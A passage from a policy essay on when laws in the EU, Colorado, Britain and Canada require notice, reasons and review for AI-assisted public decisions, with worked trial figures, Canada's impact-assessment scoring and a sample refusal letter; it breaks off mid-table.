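Oddly, this means the woman's right to learn about the summary would depend on how a vendor had packaged its software. If the agency bought the two tools separately, it must tell her within 30 days what role the score played in her denial, but it need not mention the summary. If a single product produced both the score and the summary, the law covers it because it did not "solely" summarise.

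The EU's draft guidelines largely avoid this problem. Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, explains that a system cannot use the Article 6(3) exemptions if it is part of a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about someone. Freshfields adds that components may be excluded only if they are truly separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A summary that an officer reads alongside a score when deciding a claim would probably not meet those conditions.

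There is still a reasonable case for exempting summaries. Officials have always relied on summaries by colleagues, and nobody expected a notice saying so. Summarising tools are also becoming so common that a duty triggered by their use would soon apply to almost every letter an agency sends. And the software should be compared with how officers really work. An officer who skims 80 pages at the end of a long day will miss things too, possibly more than the software does.

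But an omission is harder to catch than a bad score. If the officer distrusts a score of 82, she can look for evidence against it, but a fluent one-page summary gives her no reason to look for a letter it left out. The same omission can recur across a whole caseload, as the errors in Colorado's miscoded benefit rules did. If a tool left out a decisive fact in one file in 200, an agency handling 100,000 claims a year would decide 500 of them without that fact.

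Colorado's statute partly supports this point. When a person asks for human review after an adverse decision, the reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence". The legislature evidently thought that a reviewer should check the evidence behind the AI's account of a case, yet it didn't require this of the officer who decides first. The woman gets a review only if she asks for one and it is commercially reasonable. She has little reason to ask if she assumes that the officer read the specialist's letter.

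With drafting tools, timing matters most. If the officer has already decided and the tool only edits her letter, it cannot have changed the outcome, though it may have changed the reasons she gives. If the tool drafts a denial before she has made up her mind, the draft is effectively a recommendation. The EU condition about improving work that a human has already completed reflects this difference. Colorado's exemption lists "draft" alongside "translate" and "route" without distinguishing the two cases.

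A better exemption would cover summaries only if the officer reads the underlying evidence before denying a claim. Where most claims succeed, the agency would keep most of the time that summaries save. It would lose some of that benefit on long and difficult files, where officers most want a summary and an omission is most likely to matter.

### Testing influence with a trial

Most of these tests depend on how much an output affected a decision, but none of them includes a way to measure this. The officer's own account is weak evidence, because people are often unaware of what swayed them. Agencies may prefer to cite how often officers agree or disagree with the tool, but those figures can be badly misleading, and a trial provides better evidence.

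Suppose an agency randomly divides 2,000 similar claims into two groups of 1,000. In each group, the model recommends denying 200 claims and paying 800. The agency shows officers the model's output for one group, and records but hides it for the other.

| | Output shown | Output hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Denials among the 200 claims the model would deny | 140 (70%) | 80 (40%) |
| Denials among the 800 claims the model would pay | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) |
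| All denials out of 1,000 claims | 180 (18%) | 120 (12%) |
| Decisions that match the model | 900 (90%) | 840 (84%) |

When the model's recommendation was hidden, officers denied 40% of the claims that the model would deny, presumably because they could also see that many of those claims were weak. When officers saw the recommendation, they denied 70%. The files were otherwise alike, so seeing the recommendation raised the denial rate for this group by 30 percentage points. When the model recommended paying, officers denied 5% of claims whether or not they saw the recommendation, so seeing it did not change the overall denial rate for those claims.

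The agreement figure can overstate the model's influence, because most of the agreement comes from easy claims that anyone would have paid. Officers who saw the output matched the model in 140 denials and 760 payments, or 900 of 1,000 decisions (90%). Officers who never saw the output matched it in 80 denials and 760 payments (84%), so the 90% doesn't show that the model was making the decisions.

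The agency could also misuse the agreement rate to understate the AI's influence. It could cite the 10% of cases where officers disagreed as proof that they think for themselves, or say that the output raised agreement by only six points. Those six points are 60 people in every 1,000 whose claims officers would otherwise have paid. Total denials rose by half, from 120 to 180. A high agreement rate can also occur when the output has no influence. If officers had denied 140 of the 200 claims without seeing the output, agreement would have been 90% in both groups.

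Of the 140 claimants denied in line with a recommendation, about 80 would have been denied anyway, and nobody can tell from the trial which 60 were denied because of the AI's output. This is a problem for any law that makes each claimant prove that AI affected her own outcome. It makes more sense to measure influence for a whole class of decisions and apply the duties to everyone in it, which here means explaining all 140 denials to reach the 60 that the output caused.

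The result would help lawyers apply some tests more than others. The output changed 60 of 200 decisions, which is not trivial, so Colorado's test is met. It is less clear whether the output was "a principal basis", because it accounts for 60 of the 140 denials, or 43%, and no authority has said what share is enough. Officers rejected 60 of the 200 recommendations to deny, so the decisions are almost certainly not solely automated, and a "solely automated" test would protect none of the people the output harmed.

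With 200 files in each group, the 30-point estimate is subject to chance, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 39 points. Officers who see scores on half of their files may also learn what leads the model to score a file poorly and start applying the same criteria to the other half, which would make the measured effect too small. Using separate teams for the two groups would reduce that problem, but differences between the teams could then affect the result. The trial also measures only the model's influence on decisions, not their accuracy. The 60 extra denials could be mistakes or ineligible claims that officers would have missed without the scores. To find out, someone would have to examine the files and determine the correct decisions.

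Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Summaries might lead officers to deny 30 people they would have paid and pay 30 they would have denied, leaving the denial rate unchanged. An agency could measure a summarising tool's effect by giving each file to two officers and counting how often they reach different results. Suppose that pairs who both read the full file disagree on 8% of claims, while pairs in which one officer reads only the summary disagree on 14%. The 8% is ordinary variation between officers, and the extra six points come from the summary.

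A cheaper method for scores and recommendations is to have officers record a provisional decision before they see the output, then count how often they change it. This produces a record for every claimant, including the woman with the score of 82. The count probably understates the tool's influence, because people dislike reversing themselves, but the same reluctance may make the procedure a useful safeguard.

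None of this is very expensive. If working without the output takes an extra half hour per file, the hidden group in the trial adds 500 hours of staff time. The agency would need to repeat the exercise now and then, since officers may trust a tool more as they get used to it.

### How broad the test should be

A broad test is easy to apply at the start of a case. Under the EU AI Act, a lawyer needs to know what the system is for and whether it profiles people, and never has to work out what an officer was thinking. A broad test, such as one that covers any score an officer sees before deciding, is also harder to evade. An agency can get around a "solely" test by having an employee glance at each file, and a "principal basis" test by calling the score advisory.

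A broad test is somewhat harder to use than it seems, though. Colorado chose a fairly broad one and then had to list 14 kinds of technology it excludes, including calculators and spell-checkers, and nine kinds of activity that are not consequential decisions. Lawyers will argue about what counts as "fraud prevention" or "administrative routing", when they might otherwise have argued about how much AI influenced a decision. A broad test without exemptions would be worse, because it would cover every officer who used a spreadsheet.

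The better argument for a narrow test is that a broad one takes more staff time. If the agency in the trial had to spend an hour explaining each denial its test covered, a rule covering every denial made after an officer saw the output would take 180 hours per 1,000 claims. Two-thirds of those hours would go to people who would have been denied anyway. A rule covering only "solely automated" denials would take none. Agencies facing the extra work might drop tools that help claimants, such as those that translate letters or find benefits people forgot to claim.

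Even so, a narrow test saves this money by leaving out the 60 people who lost their claims because of the output. That seems a bad bargain when the agency could cheaply measure its tool's influence. A sensible rule would treat a score or recommendation about a person as influencing any decision made after an officer has seen it, unless the agency showed otherwise in a trial of the tool. Tools that only summarise would be exempt unless testing showed that they changed results.

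Colorado and Britain could move in this direction without new legislation. Colorado's attorney general may adopt rules on the meaning of "materially influence", including "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators", and a measured effect would be an obvious indicator. In Britain, the Secretary of State can specify by regulation which cases do or do not involve meaningful human involvement, subject to Parliament's approval.

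They would still have to decide how large an effect matters, and no single figure will suit every programme. If a tool changes five in every 100 parking permit decisions, few people would want an agency to spend an hour on each refusal. The same change in home care decisions would leave people like Ethel Jacobs without someone to wash and feed them.

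## Weighing the stakes and setting the level of duty

Most official decisions matter more than one about a parking permit and less than one about home care, and an agency has to know in advance which of them call for extra work. Some laws set a standard, such as "legal or similarly significant effects", and leave officials and judges to decide which decisions meet it. Others list the fields in which decisions count as high-stakes. Canada's federal government has its departments fill in a questionnaire and add up the points.

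### Balancing costs against errors

One standard in American constitutional law comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In March 1972, the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, compared his answers with medical reports, and concluded that his disability had ended. He could have a hearing only after the payments stopped, with back pay if he won. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off someone's welfare, and Eldridge wanted the same.

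The Court weighed Eldridge's interest in the payments, the risk that the existing procedure would end them by mistake, the probable value of more safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It ruled against him. People do not have to be poor to receive disability benefits, so the Court expected that a temporary loss would usually hurt them less than it would hurt someone on welfare. It also thought that officials could judge disability fairly reliably from doctors' reports. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that lenders had foreclosed on Eldridge's home and repossessed his furniture, and that the family was sleeping in one bed.

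AI casts the most doubt on the part of this reasoning that rests on the Court's confidence in doctors' reports. If an official reads a model's summary instead of the reports, the risk of error also depends on the summary's accuracy.

A hypothetical department makes 5,000 benefit cuts a year with the help of a model, and 8% of them are wrong. A second official could review each cut for $60 and would catch half of the errors. Whether the review is worth the expense depends on how much a wrong cut harms the person.

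| | $4,000 lost per error | $20 lost per error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cuts | 400 | 400 |
| Errors that review catches | 200 | 200 |
| Losses prevented | $800,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of reviewing all 5,000 cuts | $300,000 | $300,000 |

Review is clearly worthwhile in the first case but clearly not in the second. Catching one error takes 25 reviews, which cost $1,500 in total, so review pays for itself when an error costs more than that.

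The department probably doesn't know its error rate, but it could estimate it by having experts redo 200 cuts chosen at random. If they found 16 errors, the true rate would probably be between about 5% and 12%. A rough estimate is enough because, with $4,000 at stake, review pays for itself at any error rate above 3%.

The same arithmetic helps in choosing between duties. Suppose that 300 of the 400 costly errors come from a single fault in the model, and that a $50,000 audit finds it. Fixing the fault prevents $1.2 million in losses a year. The error rate then falls to 2%, and individual review would cost $300,000 and prevent only $200,000 in losses. A department should therefore look for faults in the system before it hires reviewers. Such a search helps less with human clerks, whose mistakes are more varied and seldom have a single fixable cause.

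Within months, the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976) that the Court's approach covers accuracy and cost but leaves out other things people want from fair procedure, such as dignity and equality. Others have made similar objections. The calculation above gives every $4,000 loss the same weight, though one person may draw on savings while another loses her home. It also doesn't reflect how the errors are distributed. If 300 of the 400 errors affected the 1,000 claimants who need an interpreter, their error rate would be 30% and everyone else's 2.5%, but the total loss would still be $1.6 million.

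A department could fix much of this by counting a dollar lost by a poor claimant as several dollars in the sum, or by working out the figures for each group separately. Dignity is harder to include. An official owes a person an answer even when the decision is correct, but the sum includes no benefit from explaining correct decisions. It is therefore a better guide to when to require review and audit, which mainly serve to catch errors, than to when to require reasons. A short explanation is also cheap enough that the department rarely needs a sum to justify it.

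Canadian courts use a looser standard, which comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Baker v. Canada* (1999). Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen, had lived in Canada without legal status since 1981 and had four children there. She asked to apply for permanent residence without leaving the country, and an immigration officer refused her in a letter that gave no reasons. When her lawyer asked for reasons, the department sent a junior officer's notes. The Court held that a decision this important required written reasons, and it accepted the notes as those reasons. But it set the refusal aside because the notes dwelt on her mental illness and the number of her children in a way that suggested bias.

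*Baker* bases the amount of procedure an agency owes on five considerations: how closely the decision resembles a court's, what the statute provides (including any right of appeal), how important the decision is to the person affected, what the agency led that person to expect, and which procedure the agency chose. Cost is not on the list, but it can matter indirectly through respect for the agency's choice of procedure. A promise can raise the level of duty, so an agency that advertises a human check on every refusal may have to provide one. The Court did not rank or weight the five considerations. A later case, *Vavilov* (2019), deals with how judges examine the reasons an agency gives.

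The European test of "legal or similarly significant effects" requires less weighing. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or obligations, as when an office refuses a housing benefit that a statute provides. The preamble to the GDPR gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. In 2018 guidance, European regulators added that an effect may be significant if it changes a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, lasts a long time, or leads to exclusion or discrimination.

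Under a literal reading of the phrase, a 20-euro fine is high-stakes because it creates a legal obligation. But if a model moves a hospital patient twelve weeks down a waiting list, she would have to argue that the delay is "similarly significant". Her illness may make that easy, but neither she nor the hospital could be sure in advance.

A standard can cover decisions that nobody thought to list, and it applies in every field. For example, guidance that the Dutch regulator issued in July 2025 covers organisations in all sectors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The drawback is that the agency is the first to judge whether a decision meets the standard, and it has to pay for the extra procedure if it does. A court may correct the agency years later, but only if someone sues.

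### Listing the fields

A list takes most of that judgement away from the agency. Annex III of the EU AI Act names particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The uses under essential services are assessing eligibility for public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, and sorting emergency calls. An official who is buying a system can usually tell in an afternoon whether it is on the list, without predicting how much harm it might do.

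The list has some odd gaps. It covers health insurance but not car or home insurance, although someone who cannot insure a car may be unable to get to work. It does not mention software that private landlords use to screen tenants. The entry on credit leaves out systems that detect financial fraud. The Act's preamble says that systems that tax and customs authorities use in administrative proceedings do not belong under law enforcement. The list would cover a claimant disputing 20 euros of housing benefit but probably not a European in Joseph Pintarich's position, with some 335,000 dollars of interest in dispute.

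The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the existing areas. When it does, it must consider how many people a system could harm, whether they are vulnerable or dependent on the result, and how easily someone could reverse that result. So the list rests partly on a standard, which the Commission applies in advance and for everybody. This division of work is sensible because the Commission, unlike a benefits office, can gather evidence about a whole class of systems.

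For now, the list has little effect. Regulation 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market by then comes under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installs a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply, including public bodies' duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. A bank that never substantially modifies an older credit model may never be subject to them. A separate deadline of 2 August 2028 applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

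The Colorado General Assembly chose seven fields: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. The list omits tax, policing and parole. The statute also excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions" that don't materially influence access to a service, such as scheduling and customer service triage. This exclusion reintroduces a standard, because someone must judge whether a decision is low-stakes. Lawyers can also argue over whether a driving licence is an "essential" government service.

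Colorado's law adds few duties in some of the fields it lists. Insurers covered by an existing state law on algorithms automatically count as complying. The main duties do not apply to medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees or, except in employment, to organisations that the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, calls "covered entities". Covered entities only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, with fuller disclosures if a model helps decide who gets financial assistance.

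HIPAA's definition of a covered entity includes hospitals, health insurers and Medicaid programmes. If Ethel Jacobs had lived in Colorado and its Medicaid programme had used software to cut her care in 2027, the statute would probably have given her no right to an explanation of the software's part in the decision. She could still have relied on constitutional due process, as she did in Arkansas. But the stakes in her case were about as high as they can be in a benefits programme, and "health-care services" and "public benefits" are both on the list.

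Lists of fields work well when decisions within each field have similar stakes. Hiring decisions nearly always matter to the applicants. Decisions about public benefits vary far more, since they cover both bus passes and round-the-clock nursing. A legislature can narrow an entry by naming particular uses, as the EU did, but every narrower entry creates another boundary for lawyers to dispute. A list is most useful as a guaranteed minimum, backed by a general standard for serious decisions in fields the drafters overlooked.

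### Adding up points

Canada's approach is the most detailed of the three. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since April 2020. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies to systems that support an official's decision as well as those that make one. Before using such a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels.

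The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version of the assessment, which has 65 questions about risk, together worth up to 169 points.

| Subject | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover mitigation steps such as consulting outsiders, testing data for bias and recording each decision. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. It then divides the risk score, after any deduction, by 169 to get a percentage. A system that scores up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

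The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set the following main duties for each level.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | General, published | To each person refused | As Level II | As Level II |
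| Final decision by a human | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Expert review of the system | None | At least one expert | As Level II | At least two experts |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Employment and Social Development Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for example, gives 30 points to a model for sorting Employment Insurance claims. Employment Insurance pays Canadians who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, officers may have to recalculate the benefit, which has created about 300,000 pieces of work a year since 2013. The department trained the model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the files with a prediction of "no change" and have officers concentrate on the others.

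Eighteen of these came from questions about data, including four points each for using personal information, combining several sources, and connecting to other IT systems. The department then earned a mitigation point for using the information in a system with no connection to any other. This inconsistency is one reason to be wary of letting departments score themselves. The department also scored two points for partial automation, two because service would be slow without the model, and one because the decision concerned social assistance. The remaining seven came from seven questions about how long the decision's effects would last, whether anyone could reverse them, and how much the decision would affect people's rights, health, finances and so on. The department chose the mildest answer, worth one point, every time.

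The department used an older version of the questionnaire, for which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. The model's 29 mitigation points were 63% of the maximum, too few for the deduction. Its 30 risk points were 24% of the maximum, just under the limit for Level I. The department therefore did not have to notify claimants or get an expert review. It only had to publish a general explanation of how the model worked.

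The questionnaire asks whether the clients are "particularly vulnerable", and a yes adds three points. The department answered no, although its clients were people who had lost their jobs. A yes would have raised the score to 33 points, or 26%, and put the model at Level II, which requires a notice and an expert review.

That answer looks stranger next to a second assessment from the same version. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an assistant that summarises old pay disputes for the staff who resolve them and recommends what to do. The people waiting for their money are federal employees affected by the government's faulty Phoenix pay system, and this department did call them vulnerable. It may well have been right, since people who miss pay for months can get into serious trouble, but it is hard to see why the unemployed would not count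 as vulnerable too.

The pay assistant scored 54 points. Its department earned 38 of the 46 mitigation points, or 83%, which reduced the score to 46. Both scores fall within Level II, so the deduction did not change the level. The assessment also gave the assistant two points for a "moderate" effect on health and well-being, on the grounds that staff would have less tedious work and enjoy their jobs more. It rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", even though the tool exists to sort out their pay. A reader would have to go through the answers to learn what the precise-looking total measures.

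The weights would be a problem even if departments answered honestly and consistently. A system that received every available point in the current version for the decision and its impact, and none for anything else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but the example shows how far a simple system with tidy data can offset grave consequences for people. The problem is made worse because departments are instructed to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know an answer. A department that has never investigated whether its errors are reversible therefore gets the same score on that question as one that has shown they are.

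The deduction for mitigation can also remove duties that should depend on the stakes. A system with 98 risk points scores 58%, which puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the score falls to 83.3, or 49%, and the system moves to Level II, where it may decide alone. With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed at Level III. The deduction presumably encourages departments to keep good records and consult people, which is worthwhile, but neither makes a refusal matter less to the person who receives it.

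Scores from different years are not comparable either. Employment and Social Development Canada had earlier assessed a one-off use of a similar recalculation model. That model scored only 27 points, but the version in force at the time put it at Level II. The later model scored higher but had fewer duties. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials who run the questionnaire call it a work in progress.

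The latest changes came on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes them as increasing transparency, making senior officials more accountable and improving testing and monitoring, with more detailed questions in the assessment. The consultation draft, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), was more specific, though the final wording may differ. It proposed that at every level, including Level I, departments should give notice and humans should be able to override the system. Departments would also have had to explain how officers used the output when giving reasons for a refusal, record complaints and overrides, and act on what they learned. Under the draft, the recalculation model would have needed a notice even with its score of 30.

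Despite its faults, the Canadian method has a large advantage over a standard that an agency applies in private, because anyone can read the answers, redo the addition and find the answer that kept a system out of a higher level. Letting certain answers set a minimum level, whatever the total, would keep this advantage and reduce the problem with the weights. For example, if a wrong decision could deprive someone of their home, liberty or essential care, the system would start at Level III, and good data could not lower it.

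### Lasting harms and small ones

Money is a poor measure of a loss that can't be made good later. The Court in *Mathews* could tolerate a delay partly because the government would repay Eldridge if he won. Arkansas could not compensate Jacobs in the same way, because extra hours of care in June don't make up for going unwashed in March. An agency can often leave review until after a decision takes effect if the loss is reversible. Otherwise, review has to come first, or the agency has to continue the payments or care in the meantime.

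The older Canadian questionnaire gave reversibility little weight. Answering "likely reversible" instead of "reversible" added one point to the score, while connecting the system to other IT systems added four.

A decision that officials can reverse may still stand because nobody asks them to reverse it. The Employment Insurance department called its closures reversible and said that an officer would recalculate a claim if the client inquired. But at Level I it did not have to notify claimants that it used the model. A claimant who does not know about the recalculation is unlikely to inquire, so the closure will probably stand. Agencies could check how reversible their decisions are in practice by recording how many people ask for a correction and how long they wait for it.

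Vulnerability makes this problem worse. A poor or ill person usually suffers more from the same loss and is often less able to contest it. Suppose an agency makes 100 wrong decisions about people in each of two groups, and corrects every error that someone asks it to review. If half of the first group asks for review but only a tenth of the second does, 50 errors remain in the first group and 90 in the second, so a right to request review would widen the gap between them. The agency should review at least some cases involving people who seldom ask, without waiting for a request.

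The questionnaire has covered impacts on disabled people since April 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). This addition is useful, but the question in the two assessments is whether the system creates or worsens barriers. A system that does neither can still rely on complaints from people who have great difficulty making them.

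Small losses raise a different problem, because each one looks too trivial to address. If the department whose errors cost $20 each made 5 million decisions a year instead of 5,000, the same error rate would produce 400,000 errors that cost people $8 million. Individual review would still cost far more than it saved, at $300 million to prevent $4 million in losses, because its cost rises with the number of cases just as the losses do. The cost of an audit rises much more slowly. If a $200,000 audit enabled the department to eliminate half the errors, it would also prevent $4 million in losses.

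The size of each loss should decide whether to review individual cases, and the total loss should decide whether to audit. A stakes test that considers only one person's $20 would wrongly exempt this system from every duty, including the audit. Looking at single decisions would also miss anyone who loses $20 every month or loses it to several programmes at once.

The Employment Insurance model is a real case of this kind. The earlier assessment estimated that a claimant whose file the model wrongly closed would lose 300 Canadian dollars at the median and 900 on average. The average is much higher because a few people lose a great deal. Both assessments say that the model is 90% accurate at identifying claims with no change, but this figure doesn't show how many underpaid people the model misses. The earlier assessment also puts the probability of a change at around 10%. If that describes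 claims in general, the department could close every file without reviewing it and be right 90% of the time.

Suppose the department closes 200,000 files a year and 2% of them should have led to a higher benefit. At the average loss, those 4,000 people would lose a total of 3.6 million dollars. Checking a file would prevent an average loss of 18 dollars but cost 60 dollars, so the department has good reason not to check every file. It could check 1,000 closed files at random for 60,000 dollars, which would give it a fair estimate of the error rate and might reveal which kinds of claim the model gets wrong. The department plans to do random spot checks.

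Its weak point is notice, which costs almost nothing to send by email. The older version of the questionnaire had no scored question about how many people a system would affect. Under current guidance, departments should at least consider reviewing an assessment more often when a system affects many clients.

### One threshold or several levels

Colorado law treats a decision as either consequential or not, and Annex III likewise sorts systems into high-risk and everything else. This two-way split is easy to explain to staff and the public, but it lets one legal argument remove every duty at once, which gives agencies and vendors good reason to make that argument. Because all the duties apply together, lawmakers who worry about the cost of the most expensive one may also raise the threshold for the cheap ones.

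Grading avoids some of this. In a checklist on human intervention, the EU institutions' data protection supervisor calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight processes where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter ones where it is low (EDPS, 2026). Under Canada's levels, a department that argues its system down one level usually keeps some duties. But the steps are uneven. Moving from Level II to Level III brings in a human decision-maker for every case, which could mean hundreds of extra staff in a large programme, so a department near that line has much the same temptation as one facing a single threshold. More levels also mean more boundaries to defend and more paperwork about which level a system belongs in.

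Both designs raise the duties together, but judging by the figures above, they probably shouldn't. A programme that costs millions of people $20 each needs an audit and hardly any individual review. One that removes home care from 50 people needs a person to review each case carefully before the care stops, while an audit of so few decisions might find no pattern. A single scale from low to high suits neither programme. It would make more sense to set a separate trigger for each duty: the total loss for an audit, the size of the individual loss for full reasons, and irreversibility for review in advance. Agencies would have to answer three questions instead of working out one score, but they already need most of the same facts to fill in Canada's questionnaire.

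## Telling people that AI was used and giving reasons

Notice is the least burdensome of the four duties, and human-given reasons and human review depend on it, because people rarely ask an official to explain or reconsider the work of software they don't know about. A series of Canadian immigration cases shows how hard it is to challenge a tool without being told it was used.

Canadian visa officers process applications using Chinook, a tool the immigration department built in Microsoft Excel. The department says that Chinook uses no AI and contains no decision-making algorithms. Law360 Canada's *When AI starts making administrative decisions* describes an early case, *Haghshenas* (2023). An officer at the embassy in Turkey refused a work permit to a man who wanted to open a lift and escalator business in Canada, partly because his revenue forecasts were speculative and the company lacked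 the right licences. He argued that Chinook had really made the decision. The judge appears to have assumed that Chinook was a form of AI, but held that this made no difference because an officer had made the decision. The court only had to ask whether the decision was reasonable, and asking for more would "elevate process over substance".

Later applicants did no better. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), an officer refused a woman a work permit and gave her relatives almost the same reasons. She inferred from the similar reasons and the speed of the refusal that the officer had let software decide. The court answered that similar reasons were to be expected because the family had filed the same documents, and that she had offered speculation instead of "clear evidence". In *Pjetracaj* (2025), another judge required clear evidence that Chinook had caused unfairness, although nothing showed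 that the officer had used it. An article on the legal news site Mondaq predicts that applicants may have to hire software experts and cross-examine officers to meet this burden.

These rulings are defensible on their facts. Chinook may be little more than a convenient spreadsheet, and if using it were enough to make a refusal unfair, courts would overturn a great many sound decisions along with the bad ones. The officer in *Haghshenas* also gave specific reasons, which a judge could compare with the business plan.

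The approach works less well when the software affects what the officer sees. If a tool fails to display a bank statement, the officer can write a reasonable refusal based on everything else, and a judge who reads only the refusal will find nothing wrong with it. *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), a law thesis on Canadian immigration, similarly argues that courts' failure to understand automated processes weakens their review of both the result and fairness.

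The burden of proof also wrongly falls on the applicant. The department knows what Chinook displays and which officers use it, while an applicant abroad has only a refusal letter. A fairer rule would require the applicant to show only that the department uses a tool for her type of application. The department would then have to describe what the tool does and what the officer saw. This would not take much work, since one accurate description of the software could be used in thousands of cases.

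### Before the decision, after it, or in a public register

Colorado's new statute requires notice twice. The first notice must come before a business uses automated technology in a consequential decision, but a prominent public posting or a link near the application form is enough. At this stage, an applicant can still correct a record or send in a missing document before anyone refuses her. A link saying that the business uses automated technology won't prompt her to do either. Telling her which records the tool will use and how to check them would help much more.

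The second notice is due within 30 days of an adverse outcome. It must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, explain the person's rights and give her a simple way to ask for more information. If she asks, she can learn the tool's name, version and developer, along with the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has passed these details on. The business may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so.

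The notice can take thirty days, which would be too late if she has only three weeks to appeal. It should arrive with the refusal, or the time to appeal should start when she receives it. Its required contents also focus on the technology, so a business could name the software, describe its role and list "employment history" as a type of data without explaining which fact in her history counted against her. She can ask to correct inaccurate personal data, but the statute does not require a business to correct "opinions, predictions, scores". The attorney general must adopt rules on the content of these notices by 1 January 2027, and could fix much of this by requiring businesses to name the main facts behind the outcome.

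Britain relies partly on a public register. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. A record describes what the tool does, what data it uses and how officials use its output. The government made the standard mandatory for departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. The register has grown since then, though outsiders can't easily tell which tools are missing.

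Few people whose claims have just failed will search a government register. A register is more useful to lawyers and journalists, who can learn that a tool exists before they have a client or a story. A Canadian lawyer with a good register entry for Chinook would know what to ask the department for. But the entry would not show whether an officer used the tool on a particular file, so a register works best when each refusal letter also names the tools the officer used.

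### What adequate reasons contain

To have grounds to object to a decision, a person needs to know the reasons for it, not just that AI played a part. Three court decisions set out most of what those reasons must contain.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court reviewed an agency's decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency doubted that automatic belts would do much good, but never explained why it didn't require airbags alone. The Court held that an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A risk score alone does not show that connection, because it leaves out the facts and the rule that makes them relevant.

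*SEC v. Chenery* (1943) adds that the reasons must be the ones the agency actually relied on. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they had bought while the company was reorganising. It based its order on earlier court decisions, but the Supreme Court found that they did not support it. The Commission's lawyers offered better arguments, but the Court refused to uphold the order on grounds the Commission had not used. The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result on new grounds and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947. The rule therefore does not guarantee a different outcome, but it makes the responsible body think the matter through. It also rules out post hoc rationalisation, which means justifying a decision afterwards with reasons that did not drive it.

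The Canadian case *Vavilov* (2019) is about how thorough an official's reasons must be. An official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to parents later exposed as Russian spies. The Supreme Court of Canada found the decision unreasonable. It said that officials must respond to a person's central arguments, and must justify a decision more fully when its consequences for that person are harsher.

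These requirements can conflict with what an agency would like to write. Take the woman whose disability claim an officer denied after reading a one-page AI summary, a risk score of 82 and two documents from her 80-page file. The agency might send her this letter:

> We have carefully reviewed your claim using all available information, including the results of an advanced analytical tool. Your claim received a score of 82 out of 100. Based on this assessment, you do not meet the eligibility criteria for disability benefit. You may appeal this decision.

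The letter gives notice of the AI and even reveals the score, but she could do almost nothing with it. A better letter about the same denial would read:

> You can receive this benefit if your condition prevents you from working more than 16 hours a week **(a)**. I refused your claim because I found that you can work about 24. Your employer's records show that you worked 24 hours a week in January, and your family doctor wrote on 3 February that you were coping at work **(b)**. I found no evidence that your condition has become worse since then **(c)**.
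>
> I read those two documents in full. For the rest of your file, I relied on a one-page summary that a computer program wrote **(d)**. Another program gave your claim a score of 82 out of 100, because most past claimants with similar records were not eligible. The score was one of my reasons for doubting your claim **(e)**.
>
> Medical evidence from after 3 February that you cannot work more than 16 hours a week would probably change my decision **(f)**. Please send it to me by 30 June, or tell me where it is in your file. Dana Wells, benefits officer **(g)**

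| Mark | What the letter gives her | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The rule | Argue that the officer misread it |
| (b) | The facts and their sources | Correct the hours, or explain the doctor's note |
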